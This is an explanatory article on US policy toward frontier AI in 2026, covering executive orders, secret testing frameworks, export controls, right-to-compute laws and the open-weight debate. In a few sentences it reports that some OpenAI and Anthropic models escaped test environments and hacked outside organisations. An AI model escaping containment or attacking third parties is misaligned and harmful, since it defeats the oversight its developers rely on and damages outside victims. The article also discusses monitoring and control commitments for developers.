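# Government Restrictions on Frontier AI: Freedom, Tyranny and State Power

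## What governments can restrict, and why freedom is at issue

Government restrictions on frontier AI are the laws, orders and informal demands that states use to limit who may build, release, export or use the most capable AI models. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, the subject became urgent in April 2026. That month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that its new Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities and strictly limited its release, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. Washington's response has so far included an executive order, an unpublished testing framework, an accord with six companies and an export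 control on two Anthropic models.

Supporters and opponents of such measures both appeal to freedom. Much of their disagreement starts from the technical question of who holds a copy of the model.

### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The label is relative, so any rule that uses it needs a threshold that someone updates as the technology improves.

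A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, explains that the weights define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. They are stored as a very large file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power ("compute") can run the model and train it further to change its behaviour.

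With a closed model, the developer or a partner keeps the file, and users send requests to a service. The company can log or refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, so a government that wants to stop the model needs to reach only one or two companies. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that such a release is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies, and that users can more easily remove the safeguards. An order against the developer can prevent the next release but does not remove existing copies.

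Advanced open-weight models trail frontier closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If that holds, restricting only closed models delays public access to a capability but does not prevent it. The same document lists the decentralisation of power among the benefits of open weights. It also warns that opening some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power.

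### The instruments

Licensing, the strongest instrument, forbids companies to develop or release a model without government permission. The United States has no general federal licence for AI models. If it did, a company could normally challenge a refusal in court as unlawful or unreasonable. It could also argue that the licence is a prior restraint, a ban on expression before publication, which US courts presume to be unconstitutional. That argument works only if the court accepts that a model is expression.

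Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs voluntary tests, and PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* put its total at more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Because these tests are voluntary, a developer may release its model whatever the result, and a court has little to review. How much required testing restricts a company depends on whether officials may block a model that fails. If the law demands only that the test take place, it takes up the company's time. If officials may block the model, the test works as a licence, and the company could contest a refusal in the same way.

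Export controls require a licence before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. The Commerce Department makes licensing decisions, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. When a model has users around the world, restricting foreigners' access can amount to restricting everyone's. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government used export controls in June 2026 to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. Companies have limited grounds for challenging such decisions in court, because the 2018 Act exempts most of them from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency. A company can mainly argue that a decision is unconstitutional or that officials exceeded their authority under the statute.

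The same department controls exports of advanced chips under the same Act, with the same weak review. Chip controls take effect earlier than any of the other instruments, because they deny a developer the compute to train or run a model at scale. They are also being evaded, if US officials are right. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most powerful processors. That month Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that shook investors' confidence in the American lead, The Straits Times reported.

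Governments can also use contracts to restrict AI companies. An agency can decline to buy a company's products, or go further and declare the company a supply-chain risk, which bars its products from certain government systems and contracts. Department heads and procurement officials make that finding. The company can still sell to the public, but the designation can deter customers who also work for the government. Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* reports that the Trump administration designated Anthropic in February 2026, after the company objected to the use of Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States and in autonomous weapons. A supplier can sue over a designation, and federal law sends some of these cases directly to the appeals court in Washington.

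Rules on content, written by legislatures or regulators, govern what a model may produce or what a company must say about it. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI oblige services to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, courts review such rules closely under the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. One small American example is President Trump's announcement that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, will require the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to the Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

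Informal pressure, or jawboning, requires no legal power. An official with some hold over a company asks or threatens, and the company complies. How much this restricts depends on what the company is willing to give up. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech the officials dislike, but plaintiffs can struggle to prove their case. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, the Court turned away plaintiffs who could not show that government contacts with social media platforms had caused their injuries or soon would.

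### Two meanings of tyranny

The phrase "protecting freedom and preventing government tyranny" covers several related arguments about these instruments. It does not belong to any single author or movement, and the people who would accept it use "tyranny" for two different dangers.

One danger is arbitrary power over what people may say, build and use. A published rule that a court can test also restricts people, but they can read it, plan around it and contest it. Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech organisation, told a House hearing that a regulatory panel could let a few Americans decide for everyone "what speech, ideas, and even questions are permitted". R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government* quotes that warning alongside an older set of guidelines for communications policy, under which anyone may publish at will and the state enforces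 the law only after the fact. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* separates the freedom to innovate (to make, buy and sell technology) from the freedom of speech. A limit on chips burdens the freedom to innovate far more directly than the freedom of speech, whereas a rule about a chatbot's answers directly affects speech.

The other danger is that the state itself uses AI to rule by surveillance and force. People fear a government that can watch the whole population or fight with machines that do not refuse orders. The two uses Anthropic objected to fall into this category, as does much of the worry about concentration of power, meaning decisive economic, political or military power held in few hands.

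Policies that reduce one danger can increase the other. A government that restricts powerful models to keep them from would-be oppressors needs officials with authority over what others may build, and those officials may see the strongest models first. If it imposes no restrictions, it avoids arbitrary control, but its police and armed forces may still buy whatever the market offers. Showing that restrictions risk censorship therefore does not settle the question of surveillance.

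Some critics also fear private tyranny, meaning unaccountable power held by companies. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argues that industry complaints that state laws kill "freedom" help those companies escape constraint.

### The United States in December 2026

Federal policy rests on an executive order that was scaled back before President Trump signed it. Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May 2026, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, reportedly after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days of early access to new models, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's analysis, *White House issues executive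 order on AI and cybersecurity*. The version of 2 June allows up to 30 days.

The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several departments to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic intelligence, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which may happen well before public release. The developer and officials select those partners together. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order has no criteria for choosing them. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, a note by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the secret benchmark with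 the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for sorting systems by risk.

Section 3(c) of the order states that Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. This limits only what officials may do under Section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. As WSGR Data Advisor (2026) observed, Section 3(c) leaves export controls untouched, and a model designated "covered" would be a strong candidate for them. The removal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same month showed that this mattered in practice. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer who disputes an NSA designation cannot sue on the basis of the order alone.

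PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026), citing Reuters, reported the testing framework complete on 3 August. Officials briefed companies on it at the White House the next day but did not plan to publish it, so what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the briefing. Several of them spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. By their accounts, the framework covers closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. Companies submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. Various officials review it in high-security environments, with no single agency in charge, and the developer's own employees may face limits on using the model during the review.

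Objections came from people who agree on little else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling", Forlini reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook known only to technology companies does not work. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, saw a "de facto licensing regime" emerging. His charge has some merit even though participation is voluntary. A&O Shearman had warned in June that developers might find participation close to compulsory in practice, given the risk of national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. The same government also pulled two of Anthropic's models, which gives other companies a reason to agree to its requests.

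On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it commits each company to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement. Its text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. The accord also does not appoint a government auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, judged it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

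Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Clayton has said that the force will review current law and consider what Congress might do, but Trump did not specify its powers, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. That omission matters to anyone worried about undefined state power.

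Two later steps added some detail. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On 3 December, officials met the accord's signatories and agreed dates. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They have committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These are still promises, and the White House statement mentions no penalty for missing a date.

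### Four positions

The disputes over these measures fall into four broad positions, which some people combine.

- The case against restriction holds that power to control AI is power to control speech, thought and invention, and that governments will abuse it.
- The case for open models holds that the best protection against any tyrant is wide possession of capable models that no government or company can switch off.
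- The case for state oversight holds that unchecked AI could itself destroy freedom, through catastrophe or through a seizure of power, so a free society needs a government able to restrain it.
- The case for binding the government as well as the companies holds that the main danger lies in state power that no law defines, and that public rules, courts and limits on the state's own use of AI must accompany any control of developers.

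## The case that restricting AI endangers freedom

Libertarians and civil-liberties advocates who oppose restrictions on AI argue mostly from history. Governments have censored printers and threatened broadcasters, and these critics expect officials to treat AI the same way if they get the chance. Few of them set out the whole argument in one place, but its parts fit together as follows:

1. People use AI to speak, to write and to find things out.
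2. Whoever controls a tool for speech and inquiry can control what people do with it.
3. Officials have motives to use that control against their critics and in favour of companies that please them.
4. Powers that a government takes in an emergency tend to outlast the emergency.
5. Legislators should therefore not let officials decide in advance who may build or use AI. The law should punish harmful acts after someone commits them.

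### A tool for speech and inquiry

The communications theorist Ithiel de Sola Pool did much of the groundwork in *Technologies of Freedom* (1983). Pool saw cheap, widely distributed electronic communication as a reason for hope, and proposed guidelines for keeping it free. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute applies the first four to AI:

1. Every medium has the full protection of the First Amendment.
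2. People need nobody's permission to publish.
3. The state enforces the law after publication, not by prior restraint.
4. Regulation is a last resort, and the burden of proof favours the least possible regulation of communication.

Under these guidelines, prosecutors could charge someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, but no official could make the chatbot's developer ask permission before offering it. Licensing and any pre-release test that let officials block a model would both break the third guideline. In February 2024, Thierer used the guidelines to attack President Biden's executive order on AI, which he argued threatened to treat developers as guilty until they proved themselves innocent. But Pool was writing about communication, so the guidelines protect an AI model only if it counts as a medium of communication, which is a question for the courts.

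*Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024* defended AI as a means of acquiring knowledge as well as expressing ideas. Lukianoff told the subcommittee that knowledge is hard to come by, and that people approach it only through a slow, decentralised process of testing one another's claims. He argued that a rule keeping some questions or answers out of AI models interferes with that process, even when the excluded ideas are wrong. He compared AI with the printing press, which profoundly disrupted Europe at first but later greatly benefited art and science.

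Lukianoff feared a government monopoly on advanced AI, but he thought regulatory capture was more likely, in which regulators fall under the influence of the companies they regulate and a few established developers end up with the market to themselves. He complained that existing models already had the biases of the expert class and refused to discuss some subjects. If rules drove out competing models, users would have no independent source to check the answers against.

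His evidence of government overreach came from related areas. His organisation, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, was challenging a New York law that made websites "address" speech someone finds humiliating and a Utah law that required social media users to prove their age. It had also objected to federal funding of AI tools for detecting disfavoured speech. These examples show legislators and agencies trying to control online speech, but none involves a government restricting an AI model to control what it tells people. That part of the case was therefore a prediction when he testified.

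The second premise also fits some restrictions better than others. Officials who approve each model before release can make approval depend on how the model answers political questions. Limits on chip exports don't give officials that opportunity, although they do give them some say over who can build a model at all.

### Why officials might misuse control

In June 2026, Thierer gave the fullest recent account of officials' motives in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He mainly argued against nationalisation, which he called "hard" when the government owns a company outright and "soft" when it takes shares or a cut of the profits. By then, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies, and senior Trump administration officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic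 about shares or profit-sharing.

Thierer argued that a government with a stake in AI companies has to decide which of them deserve support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses are acceptable. The companies then have reason to put more effort into pleasing officials than into winning customers. He drew partly on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with that of the existing companies. In the late 1970s Kahn ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. He concluded that the board was too captured by the airlines to be reformed, and worked with Congress to abolish it.

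Two cases in the R Street Institute essay concern the Trump administration. In the first, the government used its special stake in the partnership between Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel to block the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer reasoned that officials with similar influence over AI companies could pressure them over content. In the second, Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' remarks about Trump. Carr relied on the broadcasters' duty to serve "the public interest", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any complaint.

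The broadcasting case is the better evidence for the third premise because it involves both speech and a licence. It shows an official using a vague standard against views he disliked, but not that an official with a precise standard and a narrow question would have the same freedom. Thierer's position is consistent with that distinction, since he recommends broad taxes and generally applicable regulation as alternatives to government ownership. But he objects to licensing and extensive review of AI, and he later applied the argument to testing as well as ownership when he complained that the unpublished testing framework was becoming a de facto licensing regime.

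### Higgs's ratchet

The fourth premise comes from *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. Higgs found that much of the American government's growth in the twentieth century came during a few crises, above all the two world wars and the Great Depression. In an emergency the public demands action, and hardly anyone asks whether the new powers should be permanent. Judges and voters tolerate measures they would normally resist. When the danger passes, the government gives up some of its new powers but keeps others, and the legal precedents make the next expansion easier.

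Higgs later defined the idea more exactly in an interview quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021). He said that government shrinks after a crisis, but not to the level it would have reached without the crisis. This makes the ratchet difficult to test, because nobody can observe how the same government would have grown otherwise.

Critics have found other problems. A post on the economics site Econlib (2014) describes how the economist Tyler Cowen's objections changed its author's mind about Higgs. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were already expanding before 1914. Higgs replied to the Swedish example that he never offered crises as the only cause of big government or claimed that his explanation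 fitted every country. He also complained, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that economists had mistaken his theory for one about spending alone. The distinction matters for AI because the concern there is legal power, which a government can keep without spending much on it.

Higgs himself put another limit on the theory, since emergencies in the nineteenth century did not ratchet the United States government upwards in the same way. The Mercatus Center's *The Research Program of Robert Higgs* explains that he thought a crisis produces lasting growth in government only when the prevailing ideology allows it. He also warned against treating the state as a single actor, because American government consists of many institutions whose officials compete and bargain with one another. Both points imply that political action could still reverse a measure.

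The federal measures that followed Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April 2026 fit the first half of Higgs's theory. Slowing AI development would probably require stronger powers than any of these, with officials monitoring large training runs and stopping some of them. An opponent who accepts the theory would expect those officials to keep much of that authority after the danger had receded. Nobody can test that prediction yet, but older emergency powers offer some guidance.

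Export licensing has outlasted the emergency that prompted it. Congress let the president restrict exports of military goods in July 1940, as war spread in Europe, and in 1949 passed a supposedly temporary Export Control Act that it kept renewing for two decades. When a successor statute lapsed in 2001, President George W. Bush kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency, and later presidents renewed the declaration until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The government's action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 drew on controls that began as preparation for the Second World War. The Cold War provided a new reason for those controls, and Congress voted on them many times, so their survival does not prove abuse.

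Most wartime price controls were temporary. Congress authorised them in January 1942, and in November 1946 President Truman lifted all that remained except those on rent, sugar and rice. Some rent control lasted much longer, and New York's system grew out of it, so even this case shows a little of the persistence that Higgs would expect.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report their largest training runs to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, but the revocation did not change the 1950 law.

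These cases support the fourth premise as a tendency. A president can cancel a particular control quickly, as Trump did, but the statute behind it stays available to the next president. Someone who worries about the ratchet therefore has good reason to demand narrow statutes with expiry dates. The history gives less support to the view that a legislature should never grant emergency powers over AI.

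### Right-to-compute laws

Some opponents of restriction want the law to put the burden of proof on the government. *Right to Compute Explained*, by Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, describes the aim as letting people develop and use AI without a government "permission slip". In April 2025, Montana passed what the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* calls the first such law in the world.

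The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects people's ability to privately own computational resources and use them for lawful purposes. These resources include hardware, software, algorithms, networks, cryptography and machine learning. Legislators derived the right from the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression. Under the act, a government restriction on ownership or use that infringes those guarantees must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act defines such an interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. American lawyers call this kind of test strict scrutiny, and governments often lose under it.

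The act names four interests that qualify:

- making operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure develop a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending common-law nuisances, such as excessive noise, from data centres.

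The list is open-ended, so judges may accept other interests. If the legislature later criminalizes a use of AI, a court will also have to decide whether the act still protects that use as a "lawful purpose".

Supporters sometimes describe the law as stricter on AI companies than it is. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* says it requires a mechanism to shut AI systems down, but the enacted text does not. An operator who uses AI to control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy, and may do so after putting the system into service.

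The act would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because it binds the state of Montana and its counties, cities and towns, and expressly does not affect federal law. A later legislature can also amend or repeal it.

No state besides Montana appears to have passed a comparable law. New Hampshire came closest, but its bill ended in "interim study", which sets legislation aside, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). A separate proposal to put the right in New Hampshire's constitution, where a later legislature could not repeal it with an ordinary bill, failed in the state House, according to LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026). In Ohio, a House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, and FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) shows no vote by either full chamber after that. Legislators have introduced similar bills in South Carolina and Virginia,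 according to Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), and one in Idaho died in committee.

### Whom a right to compute protects

Critics say right-to-compute laws mainly serve large corporations. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that the text of Montana's law is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for the states. The article also notes that such bills appeared just as Meta, Microsoft and others were spending billions on data centres. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state limits on local government, told Route Fifty that companies want to sell AI "without any limits on it". She also denied that anyone has an absolute right to compute. Governments ban smoking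 indoors because it harms other people's health, and Zellers thinks they should be allowed to restrict AI for similar reasons, such as protecting children.

Her second point applies more to the slogan than to Montana's act. The act allows restrictions that pass the test, and fraud and harassment remain illegal. The Mackinac Center quotes Barkley's summary that "the government must justify restrictions, not the other way around". An indoor smoking ban might well pass such a test. But a small local government may not know whether its rule will pass until a court decides, and it may not want to pay for a court case.

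That happened in Yellowstone County, where Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data centre. Many residents came to county meetings with worries about water and electricity rates, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two-thirds of voters to approve any data centre, according to Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*. County officials were unsure whether the Right to Compute Act let them intervene. Mark Morse, who chairs the county commission, said, "We don't know what we have the power to do."

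Supporters reply that the right also belongs to individuals and small companies, and one small company is making that argument in court. CubCloud AI sued the city of Missoula on 4 November 2026 over a zoning change that blocks data centre development within city limits (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The firm has 18 employees and an 850-square-foot data centre in an industrial area, and it wants to put up another building (Yellowstone Public Radio, 2026, *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana*). Its lawyers argue that a blanket ban covering such a firm cannot be narrowly tailored to noise, light or pollution. The city attorney answers that the act does not entitle data centre companies to locate wherever they want.

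The case may clarify the test, but a victory for CubCloud would also help a company planning thousands of acres, because the act makes no distinction by size. Some supporters want that result. The Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank that helped bring the suit, had promoted the bill as a way to make the state a "world-class destination for AI and Data Center investment", in a statement reproduced in the Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act*. Opponents of restriction can still cite Lukianoff's 2024 warning to Congress, made before Montana passed its act, that heavy regulation would itself leave AI in fewer hands. That warning supports the case against costly rules for every developer, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is a much weaker argument against a rule that applies only above a size threshold, and Montana's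 act requires governments to justify both kinds of rule under the same test.

### Drugs, aircraft and the printing press

Free countries license many dangerous things. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. Most democracies have similar systems, and few of their citizens regard them as tyranny. Supporters of licensing can reasonably argue that if a frontier model can help someone break into a power grid, its developer should face requirements at least as strict as a drug maker's.

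Opponents can answer that a pill does not carry ideas. Pool and Lukianoff think the proper comparison is with the printing press, which England licensed until 1695 and free countries no longer license. This reply is weaker when officials test only for a specific dangerous ability. Checking whether a model can break into computer networks is more like inspecting an aircraft's wings than reading a manuscript. But blocking a model because it can attack networks also takes it away from people who use it to write and study, a problem that drug and aircraft regulators do not face in quite the same way.

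They can also argue that licensing AI would give officials more discretion than licensing drugs does. A drug regulator judges whether a particular product works for a stated condition and at what risk. A general-purpose model has no single use, so an office deciding whether it was "safe" could consider almost anything, including the model's politics. The secrecy of the current American testing framework makes this worry harder to dismiss. A statute could address much of it by naming the abilities that officials may test for and publishing the threshold, which would make the licence more like those the public already accepts.

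Aviation gives each side some support. Thierer uses the Civil Aeronautics Board to show how regulators come to protect established companies. Congress closed the Board, ending the government's control over who could compete, but kept the separate system of safety certification, which controls which aircraft can fly. That system has existed alongside a competitive airline industry ever since. Higgs considered public health rules the most compelling examples of regulation that deals with harm to outsiders, because contagious disease spreads to people who never agreed to the risk. An opponent of AI licensing who accepts that reasoning has to explain why a model that helps attackers shut down a hospital's computers is different.

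## The case that open models protect freedom

Advocates of open models want to make a licensing office less dangerous by giving people an alternative to licensed models. If enough people hold their own copy of a capable model, no official can take it away from a critic, and no company can set the terms on which everyone uses AI. Many libertarians agree, but the argument concerns corporate power as much as state power, so it also attracts people who would support regulating AI companies in other ways.

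### Howard and Buterin

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, set out an early version in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was answering *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier developers and possibly licences. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never help someone do harm.
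2. A regulator who demands such a guarantee has to keep the public away from the model itself and let people use only a restricted service.
3. Anyone with full access, such as the developer's staff or a thief who copies the weights, can do far more than someone who uses the service.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the few groups with full access could become more powerful than any state.
5. The law should therefore regulate what people do with models, not who may develop them.

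Howard favoured liability for people who cause harm, disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and better protection for places such as chemical laboratories.

Later events have weakened some of Howard's supporting claims. He maintained that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model only calculates numbers until someone uses it. But the OpenAI and Anthropic models that hacked outside organisations in 2026 had escaped from test environments, so a developer can cause harm before offering a model to anyone. He also thought society had time to wait and learn, and cited a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. AI has advanced too quickly since then for that forecast to be very convincing.

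The fourth step has a bigger problem. If full access to a model is enough to dominate a country, giving everyone access also gives that power to people who want to attack a hospital or release a virus. Howard replied that most people are not malicious, and that the world's security experts would protect everyone better if they had full access too. His argument holds only if defenders gain at least as much from a new model as attackers do.

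Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, paid more attention to that condition. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he praised technology in general but said AI is fundamentally different and deserves unusual care. He also complained that too many plans involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", in a passage quoted by the crypto news site Unchained. His alternative, "d/acc", is to deliberately speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, without putting a small group in charge. The name is short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration.

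Buterin wants power spread widely, but he does not treat every control as tyranny. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he considered an emergency mechanism for cutting the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two if liability rules proved too weak.

### What a downloaded copy protects

The removal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed the value of a downloaded copy. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned Trump about the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Companies that had downloaded GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) released in mid-June, did not face that risk.

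But a copy of a model only protects access to the version its owner already has. The next version depends on a developer that may change its terms and a government that may forbid the release. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that by late July Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

Private use is also hard to monitor, because someone who runs a model on their own machine has no provider whose logs officials could demand. After a seven-month joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American companies use Chinese models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. Some of the best public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, but Uren (2026) points out in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that its billing records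 do not include privately run copies.

The largest open models offer less privacy than that suggests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Kimi K3*. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people who want to use such a model have to rent someone else's servers, and the owner can keep records or receive a government order. A dissident who needs secrecy will probably have to use a much smaller and weaker model.

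Outsiders can also examine an open model's internal workings. Howard quoted Stanford and Princeton researchers who expected this to make security flaws easier to find and fix. Measuring what a model can do requires less access. The British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the weights. Testers may miss flaws even with full access. The House committees warned that ordinary evaluations may miss security problems in Chinese models, a complaint that Uren called "a bit handwavy" because it applies to any AI system.

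Open weights also let users leave a supplier, and the evidence for this benefit is the strongest. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the unit of text in which companies price AI) as Chinese ones. Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility". Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes copies people run privately, and OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch models, so the share elsewhere could be higher or lower.

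In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) argues that a new dependence is forming because Chinese companies give away the weights and then sell the services around them. A customer who is unhappy with those services can still take the weights to another host, an option Fable 5's customers did not have in June.

### Kimi K3 and the threatened ban

These arguments became a dispute over federal policy in July 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it became the first Chinese model to beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. The next day, in a speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. The Atlantic Council interprets the speech as making open models explicit Chinese state policy.

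On 20 July Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering measures that could amount to a ban on Chinese models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reported that officials had studied the options since 2025. The options included sanctions, security warnings and liability for American companies that host the models. Kratsios then accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, a practice known as distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Moonshot has attributed Kimi K3's improvement to changes in its architecture.

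Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, spent weeks debating what to do, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. They had two further options, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. A blacklist mainly restricts what Americans may export to a company, while a cloud ban could have affected far more users, because few can run the largest models themselves.

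*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published by 25 companies on 24 July, asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X and became its public face, although Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding it. The signatories argued that open weights keep the gains of AI from being concentrated in a few hands, free customers from dependence on one provider and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. They conceded that a developer loses control of the weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace.

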